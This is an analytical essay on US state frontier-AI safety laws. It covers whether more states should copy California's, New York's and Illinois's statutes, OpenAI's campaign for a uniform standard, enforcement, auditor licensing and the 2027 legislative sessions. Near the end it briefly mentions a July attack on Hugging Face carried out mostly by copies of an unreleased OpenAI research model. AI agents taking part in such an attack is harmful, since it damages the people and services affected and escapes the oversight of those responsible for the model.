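OpenAI hopes the states will settle on a common standard for frontier AI, which they did not do for privacy. The idea predates the company's campaign. On the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the two sponsors of the RAISE Act wrote in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) that California and New York could create a "de facto national standard" without federal leadership.

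The company's version appears in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, a July essay by its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026). Lehane would prefer a federal law but says that until there is one, states should pass "laws that mirror one another". Once enough large states have done so, Lehane argues, developers will follow the same rules everywhere, and Congress can adopt rules that companies already follow. An American statute could then become the basis for an international standard.

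Lehane names three elements for states to copy: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He argues that sponsors often accept other provisions to win votes, and that too many of them would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork. He also thinks states should leave highly technical reviews and national security decisions to federal experts, who have access to classified systems. The essay includes whistleblower protections in its list of federal requirements but not among the three elements for states.

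OpenAI proposed the same idea at the federal level. Its June blueprint called for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026), who annotated the document for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The blueprint appeared two days before the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which was also built around the duties the states had already adopted.

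OpenAI has an obvious interest in this plan. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) described the company as lobbying for laws "that the industry can live with". Gizmodo read the plan as an effort to make the rules as favorable to the company as possible across the country. But Politico also reported that one critic, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois approach, with its mandatory audits.

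The three laws reserve their heavy duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This makes it a weak objection, at least for startups, to say that rules the biggest firms welcome will protect them from smaller rivals, though the objection is common. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, calls using rules this way a "regulatory moat", but also reports that OpenAI wants national rules that would exempt startups.

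The concern about compliance costs has more force for companies just above the revenue threshold. If an audit and the staff to support it cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.5% of revenue for a developer earning $600 million and 0.015% for one earning $20 billion. The larger company could also spread the work over more models. But half a percent of revenue is unlikely to keep a company out of a business where training runs cost far more.

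A better objection is that once three states have the same law, a company can describe any stricter proposal as a threat to uniformity, whatever its merits. OpenAI did this in Massachusetts, where it asked negotiators to copy the Illinois act instead of requiring outside evaluations. Lehane's warning about "highly technical reviews" covers those evaluations too. The largest developers also helped decide which rules the common standard would include.

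The argument still has merit, because separate evaluations for several states would duplicate work, and federal evaluators are better placed to test a model against classified information about weapons. But uniformity is as much a reason for later states to match the strictest existing law as the mildest. New York and California could restore uniformity by adopting the Illinois audit.

### What a fourth copy would add

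If Oregon enacted the California text word for word in 2027, readers there would gain nothing new to read, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already publish their frameworks. Akerman compares the Illinois act to federal securities law, and on that model one accurate disclosure serves readers in every state.

Oregon's attorney general, however, could now sue. A developer that published a false statement about catastrophic risk would already face up to $1 million for a first violation in each of California, New York and Illinois, and Oregon would raise the maximum total from $3 million to $4 million. The extra $1 million would hardly matter to the largest companies, but another possible enforcer might. One state's attorney general may have few staff, other priorities or a political reason to avoid suing a large employer. California has the strongest economic ties to the developers,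 so enforcement from elsewhere has some value.

Passing similar laws in more states also helps keep the standard in force if one state stops enforcing its law or loses in court. If California agreed to stop enforcing SB 53 in return for federal grants, New York and Illinois could still enforce their own laws. The three states are also in different federal appeals circuits, so a ruling that struck down SB 53 on free speech grounds would not bind courts in the other two, unless the Supreme Court took the case.

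The drawback of this protection is that each new law also gives opponents another place to sue. A trade association that expected to lose in San Francisco could challenge a copy in a more sympathetic circuit, and a win there would encourage challenges to the rest.

Whistleblower protection is the one duty for which location matters, because employment rules usually depend on where a person works. Anyone can read a published framework, but a safety researcher at a laboratory's office in Seattle or Austin might not be able to rely on California's whistleblower section. A state with such an office could protect people who aren't already covered by copying a few paragraphs. New York would gain the most, since it already has a frontier law but no whistleblower protection in it.

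The political argument for another copy is that it adds weight in Congress. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reported in September that the 23 states had jointly asked Congress to act, warning of danger to national security and infrastructure. Far fewer states have passed frontier laws themselves. Members of Congress from a state with its own law also have a reason to resist a federal rule that would override it.

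Nineteen state privacy laws did not produce a federal one, and California's congressional delegation helped stop a bill that would have displaced the state's own law. This suggests that further copies of the AI safety laws are more likely to block a federal law that bars stricter state rules than to bring about a federal minimum standard. That may be reason enough to pass another copy, for a legislator who wants strong rules to survive.

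A state adds more by creating a new duty than by copying an existing one, because a duty in one state can change what people everywhere know about a developer. Once the Illinois audits begin, anyone will be able to read at least a summary of the auditors' findings. One state's broader definition of a critical safety incident would probably have required a developer to decide whether to report July's Hugging Face attack. Once one state has adopted such a duty, the next state to copy it adds little, as with the framework.

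### What a fourth copy would cost

The most visible burden of more state laws is paperwork. California and New York normally require large developers to send the state a summary of their internal-use risks every three months. If ten states had the same rule, a developer would send 40 summaries a year, and it might also pay ten fees and renew ten registrations. Companies can automate most of this work. They would find it harder to deal with ten sets of officials who may interpret the same wording differently.

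For example, all three laws require a new transparency report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, and Crowell & Moring points out that the Illinois act does not define the word. Suppose a company retrains a released model to write better code, and the model's hacking ability also rises. California might consider the change too small to report, while New York's office could issue a rule that any measurable increase in hacking ability is substantial. The company would then need a different policy in each state, or have to follow the stricter one in both, even though the two statutes match.

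The wording of the state laws will also change over time. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026), the Center for Data Innovation argued that the legal definition of a frontier model has to follow the technology, because a definition that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models and one that is too narrow misses dangerous ones. CSIS similarly suggests that policymakers might want to raise the threshold to 10^27 operations if models above 10^26 prove safe, or lower it if smaller models catch up.

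California may be the first to change its threshold, since the first review of its definitions is due by 1 January 2027. If it raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, SB 53 would no longer cover the startup from the earlier examples, with its 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but the New York and Illinois laws still would. Each further copy adds another statute that a legislature has to remember to amend. A new state could reduce the problem by letting an agency update its threshold to match California's, though legislators may dislike handing the decision to another state.

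Another copy would also take up legislators' time. MultiState observed that, before the Illinois bill took off, AI safety advocates had seemed ready to spend 2026 implementing California's law. That work is unfinished. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists decisions California still faces, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports. Ziosi expects the state to need stronger evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. California's choices will affect developers everywhere, whereas a fourth statute would mostly repeat duties they already have.

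Copying an existing law takes a legislature little time. Illinois passed its act 16 days after the text appeared, partly because so much of it already existed. Advocates have more work to do, since they must find sponsors, answer the trade associations and, in a Republican state, perhaps face opposition from the White House. That effort makes more sense for a bill that adds something new.

### Auditors as a sign of convergence

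In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors that may eventually bring it closer to Illinois. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

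Neither measure adds an audit duty to SB 53, so California is setting rules for auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. Illinois requires audits but has almost no rules on who counts as competent to do them. The two approaches fit together well. An auditor doing Illinois-required work inside a San Francisco laboratory might well need to register in California, depending on how officials there interpret "AI audit". If so, California's standards would in effect govern much of the work that Illinois law requires. Having its own auditors would also make it easier for California to require audits later, since one of the main objections to SB 315 was that "nobody is qualified".

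Virginia may join them. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators there to consider a licensing bill in early 2027, after the study that HB 797 ordered. The Massachusetts proposal would have the state's attorney general explore licensing too. Four states could end up with separate registers of auditors, a profession that is likely to be very small. A clause accepting auditors approved by another state would prevent that, and would be more useful to copy than the definition of a frontier model.

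### The 2027 sessions

As of early December 2026, no legislator is publicly known to have filed a frontier bill for a 2027 session. This means little so early, because most legislatures convene in January and the combined bills of 2026 first appeared in mid-January. Virginia's licensing bill is the clearest prospect, but it would regulate auditors, not developers. New Jersey's A5275 does not need refiling because the state's session runs through 2027, but it is unclear whether the bill concerns frontier developers.

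California legislators questioned AI company executives and experts at a committee hearing in October, and Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that the legislators wanted a broad set of new rules. An expansion of SB 53 is therefore plausible, and it would change the text that other states have been copying.

The states that have frontier laws cooperate only informally. In early September five of the laws' sponsors, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), signed a joint statement asking the frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" among themselves, with third-party verification. The other signatories were Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. According to Wiener's office, the appeal came as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach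 the company's "critical" level for hacking ability.

The sponsors wrote that the agreement would not replace government action and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments currently act. They addressed their statement to companies and did not propose that other states copy their laws or that the three states coordinate enforcement.

States may be able to coordinate enforcement without new laws. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York share its confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This suits New York because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. Narayan is concerned about models that labs run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the agents in the Hugging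 Face attack, for example, were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model.

Sharing would give officials in a state like Oregon early warning about such models without a frontier law of their own. They would still depend on New York's consent and its confidentiality rules, and they could not fine a developer that failed to report. For a state that mainly wants information, sharing would be much easier than passing a fourth copy.
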